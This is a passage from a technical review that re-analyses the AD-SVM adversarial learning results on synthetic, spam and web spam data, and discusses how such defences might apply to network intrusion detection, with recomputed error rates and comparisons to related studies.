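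One advantage of the restrained model is that a learner who has to guess the constant is less likely to ruin the classifier. As long as Cδ is above zero, the adversary can never cover the whole gap to the target, so well-separated classes stay apart however harsh the setting, whereas a free-range adversary can go past the benign data. A bad guess still matters. At f_attack = 0.7, the accuracy of restrained training ranges from 0.505 to 0.954 depending on Cδ, and no one setting is best at every attack strength. Zhou and colleagues still write in their later survey that restrained training does very well "regardless of how severe the real attacks are". *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) listed as an open question whether any training method achieves the best trade-off for adversaries of every strength.

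Zhou and colleagues observe that the restrained learner does best when its assumption matches the real attack. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (2026) reports the same for neural networks. In the 2012 data, the match may be closer than the claim of an unbiased test suggests. The plots run from roughly −0.2 to 0.2 on both axes. If the two class centres lie on opposite sides of zero in both features, the relative gap between most malicious points and the target is 1, and the adversary may cover a share 1 − Cδ of it. Setting Cδ to 0.5 then prepares the learner for movement halfway to the centroid, and setting it to 0.3 prepares it for movement 70% of the way. These are the best restrained settings against f_attack = 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

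### Overlapping data

In the second data set, many malicious points lie close to the boundary before any attack. For this set, Zhou and colleagues fixed Cδ at 1 and varied Cξ from 0.1 to 0.9. The restrained row lists the lowest and highest accuracy across the five settings.

| Learner | f_attack = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.932 | 0.859 | 0.715 | 0.575 |
| One-class SVM | 0.936 | 0.758 | 0.611 | 0.527 |
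| Restrained, Cξ = 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.930–0.935 | 0.855–0.860 | 0.717–0.721 | 0.575–0.578 |
| Cf = 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.884 | 0.771 | 0.609 |
| Cf = 0.3 | 0.859 | 0.848 | 0.807 | 0.687 |
| Cf = 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.638 |
| Cf = 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At f_attack = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the free-range learner with Cf = 0.1 beats every restrained setting, and without an attack it is at most 0.007 behind. These results contradict Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the restrained learner is again more robust. The restrained learner avoids the heavy losses of the harsher free-range settings, but it does so by performing almost exactly like an ordinary SVM.

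In the free-range results, a more conservative learner does better under attack but worse without one. At Cf = 0.3, the learner gains 0.092 over the ordinary SVM when f_attack is 0.5 and loses 0.073 when nobody attacks. If spammers disguise only some of their messages, all at f_attack = 0.5, this setting beats the ordinary SVM once they disguise more than about 44% of them. At Cf = 0.1, the gain is 0.056 and the loss only 0.004, so the threshold is about 7%, although a loss that small could be noise. Both thresholds would be higher for a filter whose users mind a blocked legitimate message more than a missed spam message.

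Zhou and colleagues attribute the restrained learner's small improvement to overlap between the classes, which makes them hard to tell apart with or without an attack. Overlap limits what any linear classifier can achieve, but it cannot explain why a ninefold increase in Cξ had almost no effect. On the same data, raising Cf from 0.1 to 0.3 changed accuracy by up to 0.078.

The choice of Cδ = 1 offers a better explanation. With this setting, a feature cannot move if the point and its target have opposite signs on it, so changing Cξ has no effect on that feature. The plots show data on both sides of zero. If the benign centroid lies on one side and most malicious points on the other, the learner trains against an attack that can barely move those points, and the result is close to an ordinary SVM at every Cξ.

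Zhou and colleagues do not give the class means, so this remains a deduction. One could test it by adding the same constant to every feature value, making them all positive, and training again. This shift would not affect an ordinary SVM, so any new sensitivity to Cξ would have to come from the attack model. The paper's web spam data already provide a partial check, because their features are rescaled counts and cannot be negative. On these data, with Cδ again fixed at 1, the results do change with Cξ.

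## Results on spam data

Zhou and colleagues also tested AD-SVM on real emails and web pages. They used the same simulated attack as before, which moves each malicious test point a fraction f_attack of the way toward a random benign one. On the emails, the two attack models did about equally well. On the web pages, the restrained model did clearly better, but the reported accuracy doesn't count the false alarms it caused.

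### The emails and the web pages

Spambase contains 1,813 spam messages (39.4%) and 2,788 legitimate ones (60.6%), according to *Handling Imbalanced Datasets Through Optimum-Path Forest* (2022). Besides the word percentages, its features include six for characters such as punctuation marks and three for capital letters. Zhou and colleagues trained each learner on about 230 emails from one half of the collection and tested it on the other half.

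Training on so little data produced weak filters. The ordinary SVM in the 2012 tests misclassified about 12% of emails before any attack, whereas the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) reports a typical error of about 7%. The reported gains are therefore relative to a poor baseline, and they might differ for a filter trained on thousands of messages.

The spam in the web spam data consists of web pages "designed to manipulate search engines" (*Local case-control sampling*, 2013), not email. Zhou and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the 350,000 pages. The people who prepared the data treated any n consecutive bytes as a word, and Zhou and colleagues used the version with n = 1. Each feature therefore counts one byte value, which in plain English text is a single character. A learner can use how often "e" or "$" appears on a page, but can't tell whether the page contains the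 word "casino".

### Accuracy under attack

The figures below are averages over 10 random runs. Zhou and colleagues reported results for the two attack models separately, each with its own results for the ordinary SVM, so the baseline for each AD-SVM row is the SVM row above it.

| Data | Learner | f_attack = 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Ordinary SVM | 0.881 | 0.742 | 0.680 | 0.586 |
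| | Cf = 0.3 | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.588 |
| | Cf = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.591 |
| | Cf = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.598 |
| Spambase | Ordinary SVM | 0.884 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.591 |
| | Cδ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.586 |
| | Cδ = 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.597 |
| Web spam | Ordinary SVM | 0.874 | 0.644 | 0.534 | 0.427 |
| | Cf = 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.463 |
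| | Cf = 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.643 | 0.436 |
| | Cf = 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Web spam | Ordinary SVM | 0.871 | 0.659 | 0.512 | 0.428 |
| | Cξ = 0.3 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.597 | 0.444 |
| | Cξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.641 | 0.454 |
| | Cξ = 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.749 | 0.671 | 0.478 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the repeated SVM rows give some idea of the noise. Results for the same method on the same data differ by up to 0.019 on Spambase and 0.022 on web spam, so smaller differences between learners are weak evidence that one is better than another.

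On Spambase at f_attack = 0.5, the free-range learner with Cf = 0.5 scores 0.836 against 0.742 for the ordinary SVM, and the restrained learner with Cδ = 0.5 scores 0.849 against 0.761. With no attack, each scores about 0.01 lower than the ordinary SVM. Either learner would outperform the ordinary SVM if spammers disguised more than about 10% of their messages at this strength.

The two attack models perform about equally well on Spambase. The restrained learner scores 0.849 and the free-range learner 0.836, but the restrained learner's SVM baseline is also higher. Averaged over all five settings and all five attack strengths, the free-range model scores 0.785 and the restrained model 0.782. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that the restrained model performs more consistently, but the Spambase results don't support that.

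The web page results are the paper's best evidence for the restrained model. With Cξ = 0.5, the restrained learner raises accuracy at f_attack = 0.5 from the ordinary SVM's 0.659 to 0.772, and lowers accuracy without an attack from 0.871 to 0.855. The free-range learner with Cf = 0.3 achieves a smaller gain, from 0.644 to 0.732, and its accuracy without an attack falls from 0.874 to 0.760. At this attack strength, the restrained learner overtakes the ordinary SVM once spammers disguise about 12% of their pages, while the free-range learner does so only at about 56%. At Cξ = 0.7, the restrained learner beats every free-range setting at every attack strength up to 0.7.

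On web spam without attacks, the restrained learner loses nothing at Cξ = 0.1 and 0.3, where it scores 0.873 and 0.870, but it loses 0.016, 0.030 and 0.049 at Cξ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that it loses nothing in the absence of attacks.

They attribute the difference between the data sets to Spambase being well separated and web spam being cluttered near the boundary. But the ordinary SVM is about equally accurate on both before an attack, at 0.88 and 0.87. The free-range formula suggests another reason. The free-range adversary disguises a feature that is high in spam by lowering it toward its minimum, which is usually zero for a word or character count. Many typical spam words hardly occur in legitimate mail. If a word averages 0.2% in spam and 0.01% in legitimate mail, the adversary closes the gap between the averages only at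 Cf = 0.95. Common characters, however, occur on every page. If one averages 0.10 in spam and 0.08 in legitimate pages, the adversary closes the gap at Cf = 0.2. At some values of Cf, a free-range learner would then have to discard most of its evidence on web pages but could still use plenty of it on emails. The learned weights would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report them.

### When spam is a copy of legitimate data

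At f_attack = 1, where every spam message is a copy of a legitimate one, a classifier that flags a share q of legitimate messages also flags a share q of the spam. With a share π of spam in the test data, its expected accuracy is

πq + (1 − π)(1 − q).

The classifier's accuracy therefore depends on how often it flags an item as spam, not on whether the item is spam. Flagging more items raises accuracy on web spam, where most pages are spam, and lowers it on Spambase, where most messages are legitimate.

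The figures in the web spam row are identical because they come from a classifier that flags every page. *Local case-control sampling* reports that about 60% of the pages are spam, so such a classifier would score about 0.606. Min-max training produces one when the assumed attack is too strong and most training points are malicious. At f_attack = 1, it beats the ordinary SVM by 0.606 to 0.427, but it also blocks every legitimate page. On Spambase, a filter that passes every message would also score 0.606, and none of the trained learners reaches that figure at f_attack = 1.

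The formula also makes it possible to estimate the false-positive rates, which Zhou and colleagues do not report. On web spam, with π = 0.606, accuracy at f_attack = 1 is 0.394 + 0.212q, where q is the false-positive rate. The ordinary SVM's accuracy of 0.428 implies that it flags about 16% of legitimate pages. This rate applies at every attack strength because the attack does not change legitimate pages. Without an attack, correctly passed legitimate pages contribute 0.331 to the SVM's accuracy of 0.871. The remaining 0.540 comes from correctly flagged spam, so the SVM catches 89% of the spam.

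| Data | Learner | Legitimate flagged | Spam caught, f_attack = 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Ordinary SVM | 9% | 84% | 49% | 33% |
| | Cf = 0.5 | 7% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| | Cf = 0.9 | 4% | 61% | 59% | 56% |
| Spambase | Ordinary SVM | 7% | 81% | 50% | 31% |
| | Cδ = 0.5 | 9% | 83% | 76% | 65% |
| Web spam | Ordinary SVM | 16% | 89% | 51% | 33% |
| | Cf = 0.3 | 20% | 73% | 69% | 54% |
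| Web spam | Ordinary SVM | 16% | 89% | 54% | 30% |
| | Cξ = 0.5 | 28% | 94% | 81% | 59% |
| | Cξ = 0.9 | 40% | 96% | 84% | 71% |

The estimates for web spam should be close, because the test half has 175,000 pages. The Spambase estimates are rougher, because the share of spam in a random half of the emails can easily differ from 39.4% by 0.7 points, which would shift the estimated false-positive rate by about 3 points.

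On the web pages, the restrained learner with Cξ = 0.5 wrongly flags about 48 more legitimate pages per 1,000 test pages than the ordinary SVM, but it catches about 161 more spam pages when f_attack = 0.5. If wrongly removing a legitimate page from a search engine is worse than missing about 3.3 spam pages, the ordinary SVM is the better choice, even under this attack. Accuracy obscures this tradeoff because it counts both errors equally and most of the pages are spam.

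A simpler change, raising b in an ordinary SVM, might achieve some of the same gain. It flags more pages, both spam and legitimate, without any attack model. A fair comparison would adjust each learner to the same false-positive rate and then count the spam it catches, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

AD-SVM does better on this point with Spambase. At Cf = 0.5, the free-range learner catches 69% of the half-disguised spam, compared with 49% for the ordinary SVM, with no detectable increase in the amount of legitimate mail flagged. Merely shifting the boundary toward legitimate mail would have raised the false alarms, so the learner must have found better weights.

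The harshest setting, Cf = 0.9, shows what such weights might look like. The learner misses 39% of undisguised spam, but attacks up to f_attack = 0.7 raise that by only 5 percentage points. It probably relies on words that legitimate mail almost never contains. Spam with such a word would still be easy to detect after an attack cut the word's share by 70%, while spam without one would be missed even before an attack. A spammer could evade the learner by deleting those words, but the simulated attack removes them completely only when f_attack is 1.

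None of these filters would be acceptable for email as it stands. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes false positives as "very undesirable" and reports that a filter with no false positives on its data lets through 20–25% of spam. Zhou and colleagues list cost-sensitive measures, which would weight false positives and missed spam differently, as future work.

### Choosing the constants

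Zhou and colleagues recommend a Cf of at most 0.3 for the free-range learner, and a Cδ of at most 0.5 or a Cξ of at least 0.5 for the restrained learner. They chose these ranges from the test results they report, which left no fresh data to confirm them.

The free-range advice fails on web spam. Without an attack, even Cf = 0.1 lowers accuracy by 0.060, and Cf = 0.3 lowers it by 0.114. Under a mild attack at f_attack = 0.3, the learner with Cf = 0.3 is still less accurate than the ordinary SVM, at 0.746 against 0.769. On Spambase, the advised limit on Cf is too low if attacks are strong. Raising Cf from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers accuracy by 0.021 without an attack but raises it by 0.042 at f_attack = 0.7.

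The advice for the restrained model works better, but the recommended ranges include some settings that hurt performance. A Cδ of 0.1 lowers accuracy by 0.048 on Spambase without an attack, and it lowered accuracy by 0.12 on the well-separated synthetic data. With a Cξ of 0.9, the model flags about 40% of legitimate web pages as spam.

The paper also describes a procedure in which the learner uses cross-validation to find a value that does well against attacks suggested by experts in the field, then gradually assumes a stronger attack and stops just before performance deteriorates. The result depends on which data the learner uses to measure performance.

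On a validation set without attacks, the learner can measure only how much accuracy the defence loses. For the restrained learner on web spam, accuracy without an attack is 0.873 at Cξ = 0.1, 0.870 at 0.3 and 0.855 at 0.5, so the procedure would stop at about 0.3. Compared with Cξ = 0.5, that choice lowers accuracy by 0.024 at f_attack = 0.5 and by 0.044 at f_attack = 0.7. For the free-range learner, accuracy has already dropped at Cf = 0.1, so the procedure would lead to no defence. On Spambase, accuracy without an attack is 0.874 at Cδ = 0.9, rises to 0.888 at 0.7 and returns to 0.874 at 0.5. Because of this noise, a learner who followed the procedure literally could stop in the wrong place.

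Biggio and colleagues found the same limitation when they compared eight linear spam filters, trained by two methods with four different numbers of features each. The filters performed so similarly without an attack that a designer could have picked any of them, but they failed at different rates under attack.

Adding simulated attacks to the validation set shows the benefit, but only for the attacks that the learner simulates. On web spam, the best of the five Cξ values is 0.3 at f_attack = 0.3, 0.7 at f_attack = 0.5 and 0.9 at f_attack = 0.7. Validation can find the best constant for each attack strength, but it can't show which strength spammers will use or whether they will move toward legitimate data in a straight line.

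The learner would do better to fix an acceptable false-positive rate first. It could then plot the spam caught at that rate against attack strength for several constants, and choose a constant by comparing the whole curves. Biggio and colleagues did something close to this, measuring performance only over false-positive rates up to 10%. The learner would still have to judge which attack strengths matter, and past attacks are only a partial guide.

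### Missing attacks and impossible messages

The simulated spammer makes no use of the trained classifier, which is the simulation's most important omission. Biggio and colleagues tested an attacker who does use it against ordinary linear filters. They used TREC 2007, a collection of 75,419 real emails, training on the first 10,000 in order of arrival and testing on the next 10,000. Their features record whether a word is present, so the attacker's best strategy is to go through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, inserting those with negative weights that his message lacks and disguising those with positive weights that it contains. After 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, every spam message in the test got through. In the 2012 simulation, the ordinary SVM still caught about half the spam at f_attack = 0.5. The data and features differ too much for a direct comparison,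 but the result shows that a linear filter can withstand imitation reasonably well and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

The simulated changes may also not correspond to real messages. A spammer who pastes in legitimate text moves his word percentages toward those of the pasted text, but the capital-letter features behave differently. If his message has 400 capitals and the legitimate one has 100, the simulation at f_attack = 0.5 gives the disguised message 250 capitals, whereas pasting the two together gives 500. If the filter treats capitals as a sign of spam, the real attack makes the message look more like spam on this feature, while the simulated one makes it look less like spam. The spammer could also switch to lower case, but that is a separate change.

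The web spam data set rescales each page's list of counts to length 1. A point partway between two different lists of length 1 is always shorter than 1, so no page could produce it. If the cosine similarity between the two pages is 0.8, for example, the halfway point has a length of about 0.95. Rescaling the point after the attack would fix this, but the paper's description of the attack doesn't include that step.

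Researchers cannot check the altered messages against real ones, because Spambase contains only the emails' features, not their text. *"In vivo" spam filtering* lists Spambase among several public sources of spam and warns that researchers should be aware of such sources' limitations. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) avoids part of the problem by reducing each Spambase email to 54 variables that record whether a term is present. Changing a variable then at least corresponds to adding or removing a term, which a spammer can do.

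An altered spam message still has to work. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, call this requirement perhaps the main difference between attacking image classifiers and attacking malware detectors.

### Related learners on newer spam

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tested other robust linear classifiers on TREC 2007. It compared five SVMs with the same hinge loss but different penalties on the weights. Each test trained on 500 emails with 200 word-presence features, then let an optimising attacker with full knowledge change a growing number of words. The test was repeated five times. The infinity-norm SVM, which penalises only the largest weight, resisted the attack best.

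The reason is that adding or removing one word changes a message's score by that word's weight. If a spam message scores 3 and the largest weight is 1.5, two changes may be enough to bring the score down to zero. If no weight exceeds 0.2, the spammer needs at least 15. AD-SVM has no such limit on the largest weight. Its penalties depend on how far the attack model lets each feature move, so a word may get a large weight if the attack model allows it very little movement. If spammers can in fact change that word easily, a single edit lowers the score a lot.

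Demontis and colleagues also considered security when choosing settings. In cross-validation, they scored settings on how evenly the weights were spread as well as on accuracy, so they could favour a more secure filter without attacked validation data. But on malicious PDF files, where their attacker could add keywords but not remove them, the evenness measure ranked one classifier below the ordinary SVM even though that classifier proved more secure. A learner could try the same approach with AD-SVM, preferably with a measure that reflects which changes spammers can make.

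Training with an attacker in mind does not always help. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) tested SVMs trained as players in a game against the attacker, using 1,000 word-presence features from TREC 2007. Its test messages came from a later part of the collection than its training messages, which is closer to how a filter operates than the 2012 paper's random split into halves. All the classifiers did very well without an attack. As the attacker changed more words, only InvarSVM and RNashSVM proved more secure, which the paper describes as surprising.

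Spambase dates from 1999 and the TREC messages from April to July 2007, so neither collection can show how well the filters would detect spam reworded by a language model. The restrained model would need looser limits for such an attack, because rewriting the whole message can remove a word like "free" and keep the offer, while pasting in legitimate text only dilutes the word. If the target also lacks the word, the learner must set Cδ to 0 and Cξ to 1 for that feature to allow for its removal, and the word then no longer helps to separate that spam from the target.

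## Evidence and limits on intrusion data

Zhou and colleagues mention intrusion detection alongside spam filtering in the opening sentence of their 2012 paper, but they tested AD-SVM only on synthetic points, Spambase and web spam. Neither AD-SVM learner appears to have been tested on network traffic in any published work. Any judgement about AD-SVM's use in intrusion detection therefore has to rest on how the two attack models treat traffic features and on tests of other classifiers.

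### The authors' later work

In their paper on relevance vector machines, Zhou and colleagues again used synthetic points, Spambase and web spam. They compared their new learner with an ordinary relevance vector machine, an ordinary SVM and a one-class SVM, but not with AD-SVM. Error rates from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the relevance-vector experiments used half as many training emails and added random noise to the attack. As a result, at f_attack = 0.5, the ordinary SVM misclassified 38% of Spambase emails in one paper and about 26% in the other.

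Kantarcioglu and Xi list intrusion detection as an application in their 2016 tutorial and mention a mixture-of-experts learner, AD-HME, by name only. They give no intrusion results for it or for AD-SVM. According to its abstract, the tutorial would discuss how such methods "could be applied to intrusion detection".

*Adversarial Clustering* (Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu, 2018), a later paper that shares two authors with the AD-SVM paper, used a network intrusion data set. It addresses the case where analysts have labelled only a handful of records. Its method groups the unlabelled records and draws "defensive walls" around regions that contain almost only normal traffic, so that analysts can examine everything outside. AD-SVM needs a labelled training set, so results for this method can't show how well AD-SVM would work on intrusion data.

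Ordinary SVMs, by contrast, have long been applied to intrusion data. *Intrusion Detection Systems Using Support Vector Machines* (2022) surveys detectors built for KDD99 and NSL-KDD, two standard collections of labelled network connections.

### One connection under both attack models

Many network detectors work on flow records, each of which summarises one connection. A record typically gives the connection's duration, protocol, packet and byte counts, and rates calculated from the other values.

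Counts and durations have long tails that stretch the feature box, and these tails differ between networks. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared two traffic collections that have the same features. One stores incoming packet counts as 16-bit integers, which have a maximum of 32,767, while the other contains counts too large for that format. A box drawn around the first network's data would exclude real connections from the second.

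Suppose an intruder copies 60,000 bytes of stolen data over a TCP connection that runs at full speed for 10 seconds. The two benign training flows carry 10,000 bytes in 2 seconds over TCP and 30,000 bytes in 30 seconds over UDP. Other malicious flows extend the feature box to 0–1,000 seconds, 0–1,000,000 bytes, 0–100,000 bytes per second and protocol numbers 1–17, where TCP is 6 and UDP is 17. The restrained column uses the benign centroid as the target and sets both constants to 1.

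| Feature | Original | Centroid | Free-range, Cf = 0.1 | Restrained | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 10 | 16 | 9–109 | 10–14.6 | 10 or more |
| Bytes | 60,000 | 20,000 | 54,000–154,000 | 40,000–60,000 | 60,000 or more |
| Bytes per second | 6,000 | 3,000 | 5,400–15,400 | 4,000–6,000 | bytes ÷ duration |
| Protocol | 6 | 11.5 | 5.5–7.1 | 6–9.8 | 6 |

Both models let the intruder send fewer bytes than he is stealing. A real intruder can pad the connection with extra bytes, but he can't remove the payload. If the learner gives the byte count a positive weight, training protects against a reduction that cannot happen and may discard good evidence. An intruder could also split the data over several connections, but neither model covers this, because splitting creates additional records and each model moves one existing point.

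The intruder's easiest disguise is to halve the transfer rate. The transfer then takes 20 seconds at 3,000 bytes per second, which is exactly the benign average rate. Neither model allows this at the settings in the table. The free-range model allows the longer duration but would need Cf = 0.5 to allow the lower rate. The restrained model doesn't allow the longer duration at any setting, because 20 seconds exceeds the target of 16.

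The centroid doesn't describe a possible connection. It lists 20,000 bytes in 16 seconds at 3,000 bytes per second, when the true rate would be 1,250, because an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Its protocol number is 11.5, which no protocol has. Choosing a real benign flow as the target only partly solves the problem. A record halfway between the intruder's flow and the benign TCP flow would list 35,000 bytes in 6 seconds at 5,500 bytes per second, when the true rate would be 5,833.

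Separate budgets for each feature can hold the protocol fixed and stop the byte count from falling, but they can't keep related features consistent. Some of these relations are linear, such as a total that equals the sum of its parts, or a mean that lies between a minimum and a maximum. The learner could add these as constraints on the displacement. Duality would still turn the training problem into a quadratic program, but the short formulas for the worst attack would no longer apply because the adversary couldn't treat each feature separately.

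A rate is a ratio, but taking logarithms makes the relationship linear, because the log of the rate equals the log of the bytes minus the log of the duration. Logarithms also shorten long tails, but they change the effect of a given constant. With byte counts from 1 to 1,000,000 on a log scale, Cf = 0.1 would let the intruder cut his 60,000 bytes to about 20,000 instead of 54,000. The restrained model would also depend on units, because switching from bytes to kilobytes shifts every logarithm by the same amount and so changes the relative gap.

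### Moving attacks toward the benign centroid

Atif and Ali tested an attack very close to the restrained model, but on other classifiers. They moved each attack flow in a straight line toward the benign centroid, covering the same share ε of the gap in every feature that could change. The restrained model allows this movement at Cδ = 0 and Cξ = ε. Of the 29 features, 23 could change, while categorical fields such as the protocol stayed fixed. They also kept values nonnegative, rounded packet and byte counts to whole numbers, and prevented retransmitted bytes from exceeding total bytes.

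Atif and Ali tested 15,000 altered attack flows and 15,000 unaltered benign ones. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, caught 99.9% of the attacks before alteration and 45% at an alteration strength of ε = 0.2. Its reported scores imply that it caught about 70% at ε = 0.4 and 49% at ε = 0.7. It flagged 0.57% of benign flows at every strength. RoBERTa, a language model that read each record as text, caught at least 80% of the attacks at every strength up to 0.7, although this result comes from a single training run.

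A linear SVM cannot lose and regain detection in this way as one flow moves along the path. Its score changes at a constant rate, so if moving toward the centroid lowers the score, the score is lowest at the furthest allowed point. Restrained training against that point also covers every point before it. A decision tree defended only against the end of the path could still miss attacks at earlier points.

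At ε = 1 all 15,000 altered flows had become the same point, so each detector gave them all the same label. XGBoost classified them as benign, and RoBERTa classified them as attacks. An attack moved to the benign centroid reliably evades a linear classifier, but other detectors may treat it as suspicious. Atif and Ali did not retrain either detector on altered flows, so their results show that this kind of attack can work, but not whether restrained training would stop it.

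### Moving attacks within a box

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used an attack closer to the free-range model. The attacker could change 42 of 82 flow features, including the size and timing of outgoing packets, within a box around each attack flow, but could not change the server's responses or the TCP flags. Zaro measured distance on a logarithmic scale, so the box had a fixed width around each point, regardless of the point's distance from the ends of a feature's range.

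The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of benign flows. Random forest and XGBoost use decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. The small changes could roughly double a typical feature, and the large ones could increase it about fivefold. The columns for small and large changes both show results against the most successful attack Zaro tried. For the last column, Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans, and tested it on that family.

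| Detector | Unaltered | Small changes | Large changes | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 40.2 |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9 | 90.9 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 66.7 | 22.8 |

Most of the altered flows were impossible. Zaro checked eight identities, such as the one relating bytes per second to total bytes and duration, and found that on average 74% to 93% of altered flows broke them, depending on the attack and its strength. Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after each step. Under small changes, detection rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the FT-Transformer. Detection rates for the tree detectors hardly changed.

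This weakens one objection to the feature box, since impossible points did not make the attacks look much more effective than they were. But Zaro attacked detectors that were already trained and did not train any on the altered flows. A linear SVM trained against the whole box could still lose accuracy by guarding against impossible traffic, and these results can't show how much.

Zaro suggests the tree detectors held up because they relied on features the attacker could not change, but does not verify this explanation. If it is right, the exact value of Cf should matter less than which features the learner assumes an attacker can change.

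The last column covers new kinds of attack, which neither AD-SVM attack model addresses. Both models assume that an attacker moves known malicious points a limited distance, but a new kind of attack may lie beyond that distance. The FT-Transformer detected 94.6% of slightly altered known attacks but only 22.8% of unseen ones. Nothing in AD-SVM's training objective would close this gap, though nobody has measured it for AD-SVM.

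### From feature values to packets

An intruder sends packets, and the detector calculates features from them. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, therefore treat their own unconstrained feature changes as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that anyone could generate the traffic. Rosenberg and colleagues note that an altered packet must keep a valid structure. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), success rates measured on features systematically overstate what attackers can achieve, because changing one property of a packet often changes others that the attacker wanted to leave alone. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) raises the problem that even changes made to recorded packets may not survive conversion back to a packet capture.

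Evasion remains possible under realistic limits, however. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that alters only the attacker's outgoing packets, as they are sent, and evades most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time. On NSL-KDD, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) learned protocol-specific rules from the data and found that UDP and ICMP records leave an attacker much less freedom than TCP records. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) reports that attacks obeying such rules still caused misclassification rates above 95%.

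A learner could define the attack model on packets from the start. *NOS-Gate* (2026) does this for home internet gateways, with explicit limits on how much the attacker can change packet timing and size. To combine this with AD-SVM, the learner could generate many altered versions of each malicious connection, calculate their features and use the resulting displacements as A(x). Each displacement δ would add one linear constraint, t_i ≥ −w·δ, so training would remain a quadratic program. Training would account for every generated version, but possibly not for others.

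### Defects of the data sets

*Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) notes that KDD99, which dates from 1999, contains a huge number of redundant records that bias classifiers toward the most frequent kinds. NSL-KDD, released in 2009, removed the redundant records and rebalanced the classes. It kept the same old traffic, so a good result on it is weak evidence of performance on current networks.

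Many of NSL-KDD's 41 features repeat the same information. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) kept only ten, and accuracy fell from 77% to 70%. This redundancy is a problem for a feature box because the adversary can move one of two nearly identical features without the other, creating a record that no real connection would produce.

Newer datasets have faults too. Researchers found systematic errors in the labels and flow records of CIC-IDS2017 and released corrected versions. Zaro started from a corrected version with about 2.1 million flows and still removed 384,746 exact duplicates (18% of the flows). If copies of a record are in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by memorising them.

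Flows from the same attack session can be near-duplicates. When Zaro trained on earlier flows and tested on later ones instead of splitting them at random, the 1D-CNN's detection of known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Some features also reflect how researchers built a dataset. Every packet carries a time-to-live value, which the sender's operating system sets and each network hop lowers by one. In one of the datasets that Atif and Ali used, different machines generated the benign and the malicious traffic, so a detector could learn to use this value to recognise the machine instead of the attack. An intruder can change the value on his own computer, but if adversarial training wrongly treats it as fixed, the detector could still come to depend on it.

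Atif and Ali removed this feature and several others that raised similar doubts, but detectors still transferred poorly. When XGBoost was trained and tested on the same network, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 0.97. When it was trained on one network and tested on the other, the score fell to 0.81 in one direction and 0.07 in the other. Strong results for AD-SVM on one dataset would therefore not be enough to recommend it for another network.

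### Rare attacks and misleading accuracy

Attacks made up 3.98% of the flows in one of Atif and Ali's collections, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 96% accurate on it. Atif and Ali trained and tested on equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, and warn that attacks are far rarer in practice. The classes in the 2012 spam experiments were much more balanced than those in either full collection.

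When an attack is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Zaro's cleaned data contain 1,432,904 benign flows and 104 web attacks. A detector that caught all 104 attacks and flagged 1% of the benign flows would raise about 14,329 false alarms, so only one alarm in 139 would be real. Its accuracy would be 99.0%, lower than the 99.99% of a detector that flagged nothing.

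Small increases in the false-positive rate therefore matter far more here than they did for spam. The restrained learner with Cξ = 0.5 flagged an estimated 12 percentage points more of the legitimate web pages than the ordinary SVM did, and the same increase on these benign flows would add about 172,000 false alarms. Kantarcioglu and Xi list high false-positive rates among the well-known problems with machine learning in intrusion detection.

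The rarity of attacks also affects AD-SVM's training. Its objective weights every training point equally, so with 104 attacks, a classifier that passes every flow has a total hinge loss of only 208. Each benign flow that a classifier flags adds a loss of more than 1, so flagging 208 of them is already worse than passing everything. An AD-SVM trained on all these flows would therefore flag at most 207 benign ones, or 0.014%, whatever attack it assumed. If stopping that attack required more false alarms, the classifier would let it through.

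To avoid this, the learner can give malicious points a larger penalty or train on a more balanced sample. It can then adjust b to reach a false-positive rate that analysts can handle, as long as training leaves some nonzero weights.

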